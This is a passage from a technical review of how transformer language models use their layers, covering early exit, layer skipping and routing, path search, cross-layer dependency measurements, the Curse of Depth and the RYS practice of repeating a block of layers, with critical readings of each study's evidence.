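The depth at which an answer appears also depends on the token. Function words and punctuation became predictable earlier than nouns and verbs. When a factual answer had several tokens, such as "New York City", the first token needed the most layers.

Even after the next-word prediction at a token stops changing, the remaining layers could still compute something that the model needs ten words later. Their attention sublayers produce keys and values, the vectors that the model uses to find and read information about that token when it processes later ones.

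### Early exit and the missing keys and values

A typical early-exit rule computes a prediction after a layer and measures the gap between the two most likely tokens:

c(l) = p₁(l) − p₂(l)

The model stops at the first layer where c(l), the gap between the probabilities of the top two tokens, reaches a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.9 in a 32-layer model. After layer 12, the top two tokens have probabilities of 0.46 and 0.31, so the gap is 0.15 and the model continues. After layer 20, the probabilities are 0.93 and 0.02, so the gap is 0.91 and the model outputs the top token, skipping the last 12 layers. With a lower threshold, the model skips more layers but outputs more tokens that the later layers would have changed.

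CALM (Schuster and colleagues, 2022) was an influential early system of this kind for language models. It relied on training the model to make predictions from intermediate layers. *TIDE* (2026) criticises such confidence rules because a model generating open-ended text often has low confidence in the next word even at the last layer. *TIDE* uses a small trained router instead.

Deciding whether to stop also takes computation. *One Size Does Not Fit All* (2026) points out that each check requires a large multiplication against the whole vocabulary. In Llama-3.1-8B, the unembedding matrix has about 525 million weights and a layer has about 218 million, so one check takes as much computation as 2.4 layers. A model that checked after every layer would use far more computation than one that never stopped early.

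A harder problem arises with the next token. If one token leaves after layer 20, layers 21 to 32 have no keys and values for it. When a later token reaches layer 25, its attention sublayer can't read the earlier token there. Shen and Zou (2026), in *River-LLM*, describe four usual repairs:

- **Recomputing:** the system saves the token's vector and runs the missing layers when a later token needs them. In long answers this saves almost nothing.
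- **Restricting the exits:** no token may go deeper than the tokens before it, so the keys and values it needs always exist. A hard token late in the text may then get too few layers.
- **Copying the state:** the vector from the exit layer goes into every remaining layer, which computes only a key and a value from it. CALM used this repair. It is cheap, since the two matrices involved hold about 4% of a layer's weights in Llama-3.1-8B, but it assumes that the skipped layers would hardly have changed the vector.
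- **Masking:** later tokens ignore the token at the layers it skipped, which loses information.

They compared the four approaches on Llama 3.2 1B at matched accuracy. Masking required the most layers, because tokens had to exit later to make up for the missing information. Restricting the exits was faster than copying the state, even though it was less flexible.

Their own system produces all the missing keys and values by running a 4-bit copy of every remaining layer after the exit. The copies are less precise but faster. Across four models and three tests with written answers, the system made generation 1.53 to 2.16 times as fast. On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B's speed rose from 25.3 to 45.0 tokens per second, while its accuracy fell from 78.2% to 74.4%.

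On average, Llama-3.1-8B ran only about the first 3 of its 32 layers at full precision and the rest at lower precision. The speed-up therefore comes from lowering precision rather than skipping layers, and it is no evidence that the upper layers are redundant. Using 4-bit weights throughout was slightly faster, at 47.5 tokens per second, but accuracy fell to 69.8%. With a different 4-bit method, the accuracy advantage of mixing precisions over using 4-bit throughout shrank to about one point.

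*ADEPT* (Yoo, 2026) reports an efficiency gain of up to 25% for text generation and a fourfold speed-up for classification. Missing keys and values may partly explain the difference, since a classifier gives one answer and has no later tokens that would need them.

### Drafting with the early layers

LayerSkip, which Elhoushi and colleagues published in 2024, trains a model to make better predictions from intermediate layers, then generates text by self-speculative decoding. The early layers draft several tokens one at a time, always stopping at the same layer, and the full model checks the whole draft in a single pass. Drafted tokens are kept up to the first one that differs from the full model's prediction, and that token is replaced with the full model's prediction. If the model always picks its most likely token, the output is the same as the full model would have produced alone. The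 checking pass also fills in the keys and values for the later layers, which drafting skipped.

The full stack can check several tokens in about the time it needs to generate one, because loading the weights from memory takes most of that time. If the full stack accepts each drafted token with probability a, independently of the others, a draft of k tokens yields on average

(1 − a^(k+1)) / (1 − a)

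tokens per check. Suppose that a quarter of the layers draft four tokens. Drafting takes as long as one full pass, and checking takes another. If a is 0.8, the two passes yield 3.4 tokens, a speed-up of about 1.7. If a is 0.5, they yield 1.9, and the method is slightly slower than ordinary generation.

Early layers that draft well can predict many easy tokens without the later layers. They may have learned to do this from the extra training, though, so their success is weak evidence of how an ordinary model divides computation among its layers.

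### How much can an ordinary model skip?

Frozen models seem to leave little room for early exit. In *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) let a model stop as soon as a layer's scores for the possible next tokens were similar enough to the final layer's. A real system would not have the final layer's scores when deciding whether to stop. The researchers chose the similarity threshold that skipped the most layers while accuracy fell by no more than about five points.

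| Model | Layers skipped on MMLU | Layers skipped on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 4.69% | 2.13% |
| Llama3-8B | 0.18% | 0.04% |
| Llama4-Scout | 0.32% | 0.18% |
| Qwen2-7B | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.10% | 0.62% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 7.26% | 4.48% |

For Llama3-8B on MMLU, this comes to about one skipped layer per 17 tokens. Wei and colleagues conclude that newer models offer fewer chances to exit early. They also found that the middle layers of Pythia-12B became less like the last layer during training, and that an instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B settled on its predictions later than the base version. GPT-OSS-20B is an exception, since it is newer than the Llama2 and Llama3 models but allowed the most skipping.

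These figures aren't a strict upper limit. The rule required similar scores across the vocabulary, but if a model always picks its most likely token, only the top token has to match. Wei and colleagues also read the intermediate predictions without a trained correction, and Belrose and colleagues had found that method unreliable. Each test had only 100 questions, so a five-point fall in accuracy is about the size of the sampling error.

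Shen and Zou's estimate is far more optimistic. They let each token in Llama 3.2 1B stop at the first layer that gave the same prediction as the final layer, and calculated a possible speed-up of 3.3 times on GSM8K with a 6% drop in accuracy. This leaves out the computation needed to decide when to stop and to supply the missing keys and values. They also added a trained exit layer. The two estimates differ in the model, the exit rule and the amount of extra training. An ordinary vector may contain enough information for the right prediction long before the unembedding can decode it.

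### Training a router for each layer

A model can also skip middle layers and still run the last ones. In Mixture-of-Depths (Raposo et al., 2024), the model learns to do this during training. A router scores the tokens at a layer, and only a fixed share of them go through that layer while the rest skip it. Fixing the share caps the amount of computation in advance.

D-LLM adds routers to an existing model and fine-tunes it. Noh and colleagues describe its training objective as

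prediction loss + λ₁ · |R − 0.5|

where R is the average share of layers that run and λ₁ sets the strength of the penalty. The model ends up doing about half of the original arithmetic. The objective doesn't require different tokens to use different layers, however, and in practice the routers drifted towards one fixed selection. In Llama-3.1-8B, layers 20, 23 and 26 each ran less than 5% of the time after fine-tuning on a set of science questions. Most of that fall happened in the first three of ten rounds of training.

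This drift could mean that the task never needed those layers. It could also reinforce itself, because a layer that rarely runs gets little training and so is less likely to become useful. In QTALE, Noh and colleagues counter the drift by rewarding routers for uncertainty, so that random noise during training still flips some of their choices and training covers more combinations of layers. After training, a single threshold controls how many layers run.

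On seven commonsense tests, Llama2-7B averaged 80.5% with all its layers, 80.1% with D-LLM and 80.4% with QTALE. Its perplexity on written instructions and answers changed more, rising from 3.23 to 4.33 with D-LLM and 4.09 with QTALE. As with pruning, much of the damage does not show up in the multiple-choice scores. QTALE keeps more combinations of layers in use mainly to make the model robust to low-precision weights. With 4-bit weights, it averaged 79.2%, compared with 77.3% for D-LLM.

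Fine-tuning changes the layers themselves, as recovery training does after pruning. Still, the three rarely used layers that Noh and colleagues single out are not adjacent, so they were not skipped as one block even when routing settled into a fixed pattern.

### Searching for a path through a frozen model

Li, Li and Zhou (2025), in *Skip a Layer or Loop it?*, left the weights alone and searched for a separate path through the layers for each question. The search starts from the normal order and edits it. One move skips one to four consecutive layers, and another repeats a run of that length. It tries 200 paths per question and chooses which to explore next by a score:

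Q/v + c · √(ln V / v) − λ · |P|/N

Q is the total reward for path P so far, v is the number of times the search has visited P, V is the total number of trials, |P| is the path's length, and N is the normal number of layers. The first term favours paths that have worked, the second favours paths that have rarely been tried, and the third penalises long paths. A path is rewarded when the model gives the correct answer, so the search requires questions with known answers.

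All six models in the study reached exactly 95.8% on the easier ARC questions, although their original scores ranged from 24.8% to 76.0%. The 3-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3, for example, rose from 27.8%. Because the ceiling is the same for every model, it probably comes from the questions or the search. Eleven random guesses at a four-option question would include the right answer about 96% of the time, and the search allowed 200 tries.

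Guessing is much harder in mathematics, but the gains there were also large. The 8-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model's accuracy rose from 10.0% to 84.2% on the easiest of five levels of problems. However, a fair comparison would also give the ordinary model 200 attempts and count a problem as solved if any of them was correct. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the gain comes from better paths and how much from more attempts.

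The 2026 follow-up makes a more useful comparison. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Skip a Layer or Loop It?*, trained a small network to predict a path from the question alone, using paths that the search had found for other questions. The network divides the stack into runs of up to four layers and marks each run to skip, keep or repeat once. The table shows the results for the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, in per cent:

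| Difficulty | Normal order → searched path | Normal order → predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.7 → 85.0 | 51.1 → 54.6 |
| 2 | 29.1 → 72.6 | 30.6 → 32.3 |
| 3 | 23.2 → 65.6 | 29.9 → 32.7 |
| 4 | 23.4 → 58.2 | 27.1 → 29.7 |
| 5 | 25.8 → 57.5 | 26.1 → 26.9 |

The two experiments have different starting scores, so their final scores aren't directly comparable. But the search gained 32 to 47 points, while the predictor gained 0.8 to 3.5. The percentages at level 1 fit a test of 141 questions, in which case the predictor's gain there comes from five more correct answers. Most of the search's advantage seems to depend on knowing which attempt succeeded.

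Repeated attempts don't explain all of the gain. When the predictor proposed five paths and success on any of them counted, accuracy averaged 51.2% across the five levels, compared with 43.8% for five answers sampled with some randomness from the normal stack. Changing the path therefore produced more useful variety than sampling did. Benefiting from that variety still requires an answer key or some other way to check the answers.

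Li and colleagues also report that predicted paths ran faster than the full model, but running fewer layers can't account for all of the speed-up. On the easiest problems, a 24-layer Qwen model ran an average of 23.3 layers. At 13.2 milliseconds per layer, that should save about 9 milliseconds, but the measured saving was 62. The rest must come from something else, perhaps shorter answers.

### Do the paths follow the borders of blocks?

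Fixed modules could exist even if different tokens need different layers, because an easy token might not need a reasoning module. Variation between tokens counts against discrete blocks only if the skipped stretches begin and end at almost any layer.

In the 2026 experiments, 57.7% of the segments in successful paths were single layers, and more than two-thirds contained no more than two consecutive layers. This is some evidence against useful units of three to five layers, since we would expect such blocks to make longer segments more common. The 2025 search also found no consistent set of borders. It almost always kept the earliest layers, but it skipped mostly within a narrow middle region in the smaller base models and across a wide range of layers in the larger models.

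This evidence is only suggestive, because a question may have many successful paths and the search may find only some of them. Two searches could find different paths even if the model contained modules. Trying each path on other questions would help, because a path that worked by skipping or repeating a particular module should transfer better to questions that need the same ability than to unrelated ones. Li and colleagues found that their predictor, trained only on mathematics, also raised scores in subjects such as law and history, which doesn't suggest that it had learned to use a module specific to mathematics.

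## Do later layers build on earlier ones?

If a block works only as a whole, its layers must use one another's results. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts measured how much layers do this. They asked whether deep models build up complex results step by step or spread the same computations over more layers. They mainly tested Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, and repeated many of the tests on the 8- and 405-billion-parameter versions and on three Qwen 3 models.

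### Skipping one layer and measuring the others

The main experiment runs the same text through the model twice. The first run records c_l, the vector that each layer l adds to the residual stream. The second run skips one layer s and records the new additions, c̄_l. The effect of layer s on a later layer l is

E(s, l) = ‖c_l − c̄_l‖ / ‖c_l‖

where ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. If a later layer normally adds (3, 4) but adds (3, 3) when layer s is missing, the change has length 1, the normal addition has length 5, and the effect is 0.2. Csordás and colleagues used ten GSM8K problems and took the largest effect over all tokens and problems, because the model might need some layers only rarely.

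Skipping a layer in the first half of Llama 3.1 70B changed what many later layers added. Skipping one in the second half changed what later layers added much less, but affected the final predictions about as strongly. These results suggest that the late layers do important work mostly independently of one another. This would explain how a late layer such as layer 23 of Qwen2.5-7B can be critical for arithmetic without belonging to a block.

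A second version of the experiment skips a layer only for the tokens up to a chosen point in the text and measures the effect only on the tokens after that point. Those later tokens still pass through every layer, so any change must reach them through attention to the earlier tokens. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model had almost no effect on them, except for a few layers at the very top. Late layers in this model therefore seem to do little to prepare information for later tokens.

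Part of this decline with depth comes from the test itself. A layer's output at one token can reach later tokens only through the attention sublayers above it. Layer 10 has 70 layers above it, layer 70 has 10, and layer 80 has none. This should produce a gradual decline, though, not a marked change near the middle.

Both runs also use the same fixed text, so the test doesn't measure how a wrong token from a late layer would damage the rest of a written solution.

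### The change near the middle

Several other measurements changed at about the same depth. In Llama 3.1 70B, the length of each layer's addition relative to the residual stream dropped sharply near the middle and rose again only in the last few layers. The drop was largest for attention.

The direction of the additions changed too. Csordás and colleagues calculated the cosine between each layer's addition and the stream it was added to. A positive value means the layer strengthens what is already in the stream, a negative value means it erases some of it, and zero means it writes in a new direction. After a short positive phase near the start, most layers in the first half had negative values. Around the middle, the values switched abruptly to positive. A layer that erases one feature while writing another would also have a negative value, so the cosine alone can't show that the first half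 mainly erases.

The logit lens's predictions also began to approach the model's final ones at this depth. Csordás and colleagues therefore propose that the first half of the model gathers information and may build on it, while the second half refines the probabilities for the next token. This division roughly matches the one Lad and colleagues drew between their second and third stages.

Refining the probabilities can still change the answer. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026) used the logit lens to find the depth at which the top-ranked token stops changing. In five of six models, more than half of the tokens settled only in the last quarter of the layers. Across all six, the share ranged from 33% in Llama-3.1-8B to 85% in gpt-oss-20B. Some tokens may settle earlier than this method indicates, because the logit lens can fail to decode information that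 is already present.

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, looked for the same change in Qwen 2.5 models. They located it in three ways: where the cosine turns positive, where the gap between the logit lens's prediction and the final one falls below half its maximum, and where the two predictions' top five tokens begin to overlap by more than 30%. The table gives the depths for the instruction-tuned models on GSM8K, as a share of the stack:

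| Model | Layers | Cosine turns positive | Prediction gap halves | Top five tokens overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | 75% | 82% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 75% | 93% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 69% | 88% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64 | 73% | 92% | 95% |

Each measure places the change at a similar fraction of the depth in all four models, so it comes at a later layer in models with more layers. But the measures' estimates differ by up to 13 layers in the 14-billion-parameter model. Some of this gap comes from the choice of thresholds, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable. For one 1.5-billion-parameter model, the prediction gap put the change 7% of the way through the layers on GSM8K, but 75% and 89% of the way through on two other tests.

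Qwen 3 32B also differs from the Llama models. Its early layers hardly build on what earlier layers computed at previous tokens. They seem to accumulate information in the residual stream until around layer 40, and a single layer then moves most of it to later tokens. What the layers at a given depth do therefore varies between models, though all the models show some broad division of roles between layers.

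### Which layers use each other's output directly?

Skipping a layer changes the input to every later layer, so a strong effect on layer 30 may have passed through many layers in between. Csordás and colleagues also measured direct effects. They subtracted one layer's output from the input of a single later layer and recorded how much this changed what the later layer added, without passing the change on to the layers after it.

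This comes close to testing whether a block's layers depend more on one another than on layers outside it. If layers 20 to 24 formed a block, there should be strong effects between most pairs of those five layers and weaker effects across the block's edges. In the Llama and Qwen models, the strong effects on later tokens were instead between scattered pairs of layers, which were not necessarily close together. Csordás and colleagues suggest that these pairs are mechanisms such as induction heads, in which attention heads in different layers work together to continue a repeated sequence. This pattern fits best with mechanisms spread over many layers.

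The test is not decisive, because it used few problems and did not compare pairs of layers inside a proposed block with pairs outside it. The measure can also miss a connection that matters to only one attention head, because that head may contribute very little to its layer's output.

The stream's length grows with depth, which also makes connections between late layers harder to detect. Suppose a layer adds a vector of length 5 at right angles to a stream of length 10. Removing that layer turns the next layer's input by about 27 degrees. If the stream has length 100, the same removal turns the input by only 3 degrees. Most later layers would then respond little, even if one of them used exactly the information that was lost.

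### Do harder problems use more layers?

A model that solves a problem in one pass by combining intermediate results needs the result of one step before it can begin the next. Problems with more steps should therefore use later layers. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a depth score,

d = Σ l · e_l / Σ e_l

where e_l is the average effect of skipping layer l on later layers at future tokens. The score is a weighted average of layer numbers, so it rises if the late layers become more influential. They calculated it for 20 problems at each difficulty level of the MATH competition problems, and for 20 questions with each number of steps in MQuAKE, which requires chains of facts. The score did not rise with difficulty or with the number of steps.

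They also replaced one token's vector at one layer with an average vector and measured the effect on the answer. In an arithmetic example on Llama 3.1 8B, all the tokens in the problem mattered until about the middle of the stack, and then none mattered much. Numbers needed for later steps did not stay important for longer than those needed for earlier ones. The researchers infer that the model processes every problem with a fixed amount of computation and does not combine results from one step to the next.

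Hu and colleagues likewise found that models did not consistently use more of their depth as tasks got harder, from commonsense questions to school mathematics to AIME24. Models trained to write long chains of reasoning used no more of their depth than their ordinary counterparts. Hu and colleagues attribute these models' better reasoning to longer text rather than deeper computation for each token.

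Averages over written answers may hide a difference between easy and hard problems, though, because a hard problem can require more written steps without making each step harder. If a five-step solution and a 40-step solution both consist of simple additions, their average depth per token could be identical.

Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, avoided this problem by requiring a one-token answer. Their models read short family stories and had to name the relation between two people, which required combining two to ten stated relations. In some of the larger models, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the right answer began to appear in the logit lens several layers earlier when there were few relations to combine than when there were many. Most smaller models showed no such difference, but they also answered poorly.

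Curth and colleagues then changed one relation in a story, such as "brother" to "father", and restored the original vector at a single token and layer to see where the information was used. Models generally used more layers to move information between tokens when the chains were longer. Curth and colleagues call the evidence from the original models limited, but it became clearer after they fine-tuned models on the task. The small models that Csordás and colleagues trained from scratch on arithmetic also used more depth for later steps. Transformers can evidently learn to use depth this way, even if large language models do so only weakly.

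These results are evidence against a chain of modules in which each handles the next reasoning step. They are weaker evidence against a single reasoning module that runs for every token, because it could do the same amount of work on easy and hard problems.

### Do deeper models compute anything new?

Csordás and colleagues tested whether a deeper model adds new steps or spreads the same ones over more layers. For every pairing of a layer in Qwen 2.5 1.5B with a layer in Qwen 2.5 14B, they trained a linear map to predict the larger model's vectors from the smaller model's. They measured the error relative to the length of the target vector.

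Layers at the same relative depth in the 28-layer and 48-layer models generally matched best. That fits the larger model stretching the same computation over more layers, which predicts that layer 24 of 48 should match layer 14 of 28. If the larger model had repeated the smaller model's computation and then added new steps, its first 28 layers should have matched the smaller model's layers in order, and its last 20 should have been hard to predict.

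This is evidence against modules with a fixed length. If the whole computation were stretched evenly, a function that takes four layers in the smaller model would take about seven in the larger one. However, the comparison involved only one pair of models, which also differ in width. All language models start from the input and end with a prediction, so their early layers and their late layers would probably match to some extent whatever the middle layers do. A linear map also tests only whether two models hold similar information, not whether they computed it in the same way.

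Extra depth still seems useful. Csordás and colleagues compared 132 base models on a public leaderboard and found that deeper ones generally scored higher, even after accounting for width. The extra layers may improve predictions by allowing smaller steps, without adding a new kind of computation.

### The Curse of Depth

In *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that rearranged Llama2's middle layers, argue that Pre-LN is the reason late layers appear to do so little. Pre-LN is a common design in which each sublayer rescales its input to a standard size but adds its output to the original, unscaled stream.

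The rescaling gives each sublayer an input of about the same size however long the stream has become, so the sublayer's output also tends to stay about the same size unless training makes its weights larger. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a simple model of how the stream grows as these outputs are added. If L layers each add an independent random vector of length 1, the average squared length of the stream is L, so its length is about √L. After 64 layers, the next vector of length 1 is added to a stream of length about 8.

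This also makes the layer less sensitive to changes in its input. For a sublayer f with normalisation N, the derivative is

∂[x + f(N(x))]/∂x = I + J_f · J_N

where I is the identity, which passes a change through unaltered, and J_f and J_N are the derivatives of the sublayer and the normalisation. J_N shrinks in proportion to 1/σ, where σ² is the variance of the stream. As σ grows, the second term shrinks and the whole derivative approaches I.

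Sun, Song and colleagues estimate how fast the variance grows by assuming that the vectors and weights are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. Up to constant factors, they obtain

σ_l² = σ₁² · ∏ (1 + 1/σ_k)

where the product runs over all layers k before layer l. They prove that the variance grows at least linearly with depth and at most exponentially. Their abstract says that it grows exponentially, but this is only the upper limit. Read as an exact rule, the formula adds σ_k to the variance at each layer. Starting from 1, the variance goes to 2, 3.4, 5.3 and 7.6, and in the long run it grows with the square of the depth.

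A layer whose derivative is close to the identity can still change the stream. If a layer added the same large vector to every input, its derivative would be exactly the identity. Small additions can also build up. In the example with independent vectors of length 1, the last 40 layers of an 80-layer model would together turn the stream by 45 degrees.

The best evidence that normalisation matters comes from two small models, each with 130 million parameters, that Sun, Song and colleagues trained to differ only in where they normalise. In the Pre-LN model, removing almost any layer after the first did little harm. In the other model, which normalised the stream after each addition, removing early layers did little harm, but the late ones were critical. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) reports that among Pre-LN models with 12 to 32 layers and otherwise identical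 settings, deeper models had higher final variance and less effective individual layers.

The evidence for the Curse of Depth in large models is weaker because it comes from MMLU scores after deleting single layers. These scores can understate how much middle and late layers matter for written answers.

Growing variance doesn't easily explain a sudden change near the middle, either. If every layer adds a vector of length 1, each vector's size relative to the stream falls as 1/√l, from 0.18 at layer 30 to 0.14 at layer 50. The sharper drop in Llama 3.1 70B must come from something the layers learned, or from a pattern of growth that this calculation leaves out.

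### Does rescaling make late layers more useful?

The proposed remedy, LayerNorm Scaling, multiplies the normalised input of each sublayer in layer l by 1/√l. Layer 16, for example, receives an input a quarter as large as usual. In the 130-million-parameter model, this kept the variance of the last layer to about 25, compared with up to 175 without it. It lowered perplexity from 26.73 to 25.76 in that model and from 17.02 to 15.71 in a 1-billion-parameter model. Deleting late layers from the smaller model did more harm with the scaling than without it, which suggests that those layers had become more useful.

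The theory behind this is less convincing than the perplexity results. Sun, Song and colleagues limit how strongly the model's output can respond to its input by a product with one factor for each layer. The factors are

without scaling: 1 + A/σ_l + B/σ_l²

with scaling: 1 + A/(l·σ_l) + B/(l·σ_l)²

where A and B are constants that depend on the weights. They treat a product that levels off as a sign that deep layers have become close to the identity, and say that scaling prevents this. But for the same variance, the extra l brings each factor closer to 1. If the variance grows linearly, as they intend, the product with scaling does level off. The lower perplexity may have another cause, such as more stable training.

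Later tests also give reason to doubt the remedy, LayerNorm Scaling. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) used measures like those of Csordás and colleagues and found that it didn't clearly improve the use of depth. In some models, it seemed to concentrate computation in earlier layers. In *LayerRoPE* (2026), models with LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96 layers, while ordinary Pre-LN models kept improving up to 256. LayerNorm Scaling may help at moderate depths, but it doesn't reliably make late layers build on earlier ones.

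### Protein models divide the work differently

In *From Words to Amino Acids*, Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) repeated the layer-skipping test on 26 protein language models from seven families. These models process sequences of amino acids instead of words. Some predict the next item in the sequence, like most language models, while others fill in hidden amino acids using the sequence on both sides.

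Those other models have no future tokens in the usual sense, so the researchers hid 15% of the sequence, skipped a layer at some positions and measured the effect at hidden positions where every layer still ran. Late layers had little influence on later computation in most of the models, and this pattern was usually clearer in larger models.

The models that fill in hidden amino acids had a second region of low influence, in the early layers. Siji and colleagues suggest that these layers may refine features at each position before later layers exchange them between positions. Qwen 3 32B has a similar region even though it predicts text from left to right, so the training task can't be the only cause.

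ESM3, a model that takes both a protein's sequence and its three-dimensional structure as input, was the clearest exception. Its early layers had the weakest influence, and its predictions of the effects of mutations improved little over the first 60% of the stack. Its vectors for a protein's sequence and structure were very similar throughout that stretch, then diverged. Siji and colleagues propose that the early layers bring the two kinds of input into a common format and that most of the task-specific computation comes later. They haven't tested this by intervening on the common format, but the result makes it unlikely that transformers must build in the first half and refine in the second.

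### Does it help if layers differ?

Late layers can work independently and still improve a prediction if they make different contributions. Kamigaito, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity of Transformer Layers*, describe this mathematically. They treat the model's scores for possible answers as an average of contributions from its sublayers and embedding. For a correct score y, individual contributions uᵢ and their average ū,

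(y − ū)² = average of (y − uᵢ)² − average of (uᵢ − ū)²

The first term on the right is the average error of the individual contributions, and the second is their diversity. Diversity helps when the errors are in different directions. If the correct score is 4, contributions of 2 and 6 are each wrong by 2, but their average is exactly right. Contributions of 2 and 2 are also each wrong by 2, and so is their average.

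This equation holds for any set of numbers, so it can't show whether one layer computed its contribution from another's. The theory's explanation for diminishing returns requires the stronger assumption that the contributions are independent once the correct answer is known. Kamigaito and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, each added layer tends to provide less new information than it would have if added earlier. Without it, they note, the gains need not follow a steady pattern.

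A discrete block, whose layers work as a unit, could break the assumption of diminishing returns. For example, the answer might be "yes" when two features match and "no" when they differ, with all four combinations equally likely. If one layer provides the first feature and another provides the second, neither feature alone gives any information about the answer, but together they determine it. The second layer therefore adds more than the first. Diminishing returns across a whole stack would be a reason to doubt that such blocks are common, but a few could exist without changing the overall trend.

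### One broad division or many small blocks?

Even a perfectly sharp change near the middle of the stack would give only one border, separating regions of perhaps 40 layers each in an 80-layer model. The claimed reasoning circuits require two borders only a few layers apart and strong dependence among the layers between them.

The skipping results make such circuits least likely in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B, where the layers contribute to the output but barely affect one another. Such circuits are more plausible in the first half, where layers influence many later ones. But that influence extends well beyond the next three or four layers, and the strongest direct connections can join layers far apart. The evidence so far supports broad regions with different roles, but where these regions lie depends on the model and on how researchers measure them.

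## What is the evidence that repeating a block of layers improves reasoning?

The idea of repeating a block of layers goes back to Goliath-120b, which a developer known as Alpindale released in November 2023. It combines two fine-tuned copies of Llama-2-70B. The model runs the first 16 layers of one copy, steps back eight layers, runs 16 layers of the other copy, and keeps alternating this way up to the last layer. It has 137 layers instead of 80, and Alpindale did not retrain it. At every switch, an earlier layer receives the output of a later one, which never happened in training, but the model still wrote fluent text.

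Ng saw this as a clue to how models are organised. Another clue was that large models could read a question in Base64, an encoding that turns text into a string of letters and digits, and reply in it. He guessed that the early layers translate any input into an internal format, the middle layers reason in that format, and the late layers translate the result back into text. If so, running some of the middle layers twice might let a model reason more. He tested this on Qwen2-72B in mid-2024 and published the method in March 2026 as RYS, short for "Repeat Your Self".

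### The scan of Qwen2-72B

Ng describes each altered model by a pair of numbers (i, j). The model runs normally up to layer j − 1, jumps back to layer i, and then runs to the end, so layers i to j − 1 run twice. In a model with nine layers, numbered 0 to 8, the pair (2, 7) gives the order

0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8

If a nine-layer model runs layers 2 to 6 twice, it has 14 steps instead of nine. A model with L layers has L(L + 1)/2 blocks of one or more consecutive layers that could be repeated, which is 45 for nine layers and 3,240 for the 80 layers of Qwen2-72B.

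Testing that many models on full benchmarks would have taken too long on two gaming graphics cards, so Ng used two quick probes with 16 questions each. In one, the model had to answer hard calculations, mostly cube roots of large numbers, without written working. Close answers earned partial credit. The other came from EQ-Bench, a test of emotional intelligence in which the model reads a scene and rates how strongly a character feels certain emotions. Neither probe requires the model to write out a chain of reasoning.

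The best compromise between the two probes was (45, 52), which repeats the seven layers from 45 to 51. Ng submitted a model with this change, RYS-XLarge, to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking by six benchmarks that he had not used in the search. It took first place with these scores:

| Benchmark | Score with the block repeated | Reported change | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 79.96 | −2.05% | −1.67 |
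| BBH (mixed reasoning tasks) | 58.77 | +2.51% | +1.44 |
| MATH Level 5 (competition problems) | 38.97 | +8.16% | +2.94 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 17.90 | +2.58% | +0.45 |
| MuSR (puzzles set in long stories) | 23.72 | +17.72% | +3.57 |
| MMLU-PRO (exam questions) | 49.20 | +0.31% | +0.15 |
| Average | 44.75 | +2.61% | +1.14 |

The reported changes are percentages of the original scores, not points. If they were points, the average score would have risen by the mean of the six changes, 4.87, but it rose by 2.61. Percentages are consistent with that rise. The 17.72% gain on MuSR is therefore a rise from about 20.2 to 23.7 points. dnhkng announced improvement on all the leaderboard's benchmarks, but the score on IFEval fell.

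Some of these changes are small enough to be luck. MuSR has 756 questions with two, three or five options, and the leaderboard rescales scores so that random guessing scores 0. The gain of 3.57 points corresponds to about 2.3 points of unscaled accuracy, or 18 more correct answers. If the two models had answered separate samples of 756 questions, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.6 points, so the gain is less than one standard error. The gain on the 1,324 MATH problems is about 1.6 standard errors. These standard errors are somewhat too large, because both models answered the same questions and probably agreed on most of them. Five of the six scores rose, but at least five would rise about 11% of the time if each were equally likely to rise or fall.

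Ng's choice of block can't have been tailored to the leaderboard, so the leaderboard result is his best evidence that repeating layers can help, but it comes from only one block. He did not submit a model with a single repeated layer, or with layers 40 to 46 repeated, so the leaderboard can't show whether repeating the seven layers helps only when they are repeated together.

### Why a best length need not be a unit

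The argument for indivisible circuits is based on the scan, where repeating blocks of about seven layers helped, repeating shorter ones almost never did, and repeating longer ones did harm. Ng compares a circuit to a seven-step recipe, where repeating one step achieves little but repeating the whole recipe gives the model a second attempt. In one region of the mathematics results, scores improved when the block ended at positions 43 to 46, but not when it extended further. He inferred that another circuit begins there and that including even one of its layers disrupts the operation. The emotional-intelligence results had no such region, so he took this to be a circuit for mathematics.

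The block he finally chose, layers 45 to 51, crosses this border, since it includes the end of the supposed mathematics circuit and several layers beyond it. Ng could argue that these seven layers contain another complete circuit, because he chose them for both probes together. That would mean a block can include part of a neighbouring circuit without losing its benefit, which would weaken the inference from the first border.

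A best length also doesn't imply a natural unit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every repeated layer adds 0.02 to a score, while a longer detour gives later layers increasingly unfamiliar input and costs 0.0015 times the square of the number of repeated layers:

gain = 0.02n − 0.0015n²

In this example, repeating one layer gains 0.019, repeating seven gains 0.067, and repeating 14 loses 0.014. A researcher with 16 questions would probably see no effect for one layer, a clear gain for seven and harm for 14. Ng reports the same pattern, but here it appears even though no layer depends on any other. To tell whether the layers work as a unit or contribute independently, researchers must measure the effect of repeating parts of the block accurately enough to detect small gains.

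### Layer 33 of Qwen3.5-27B

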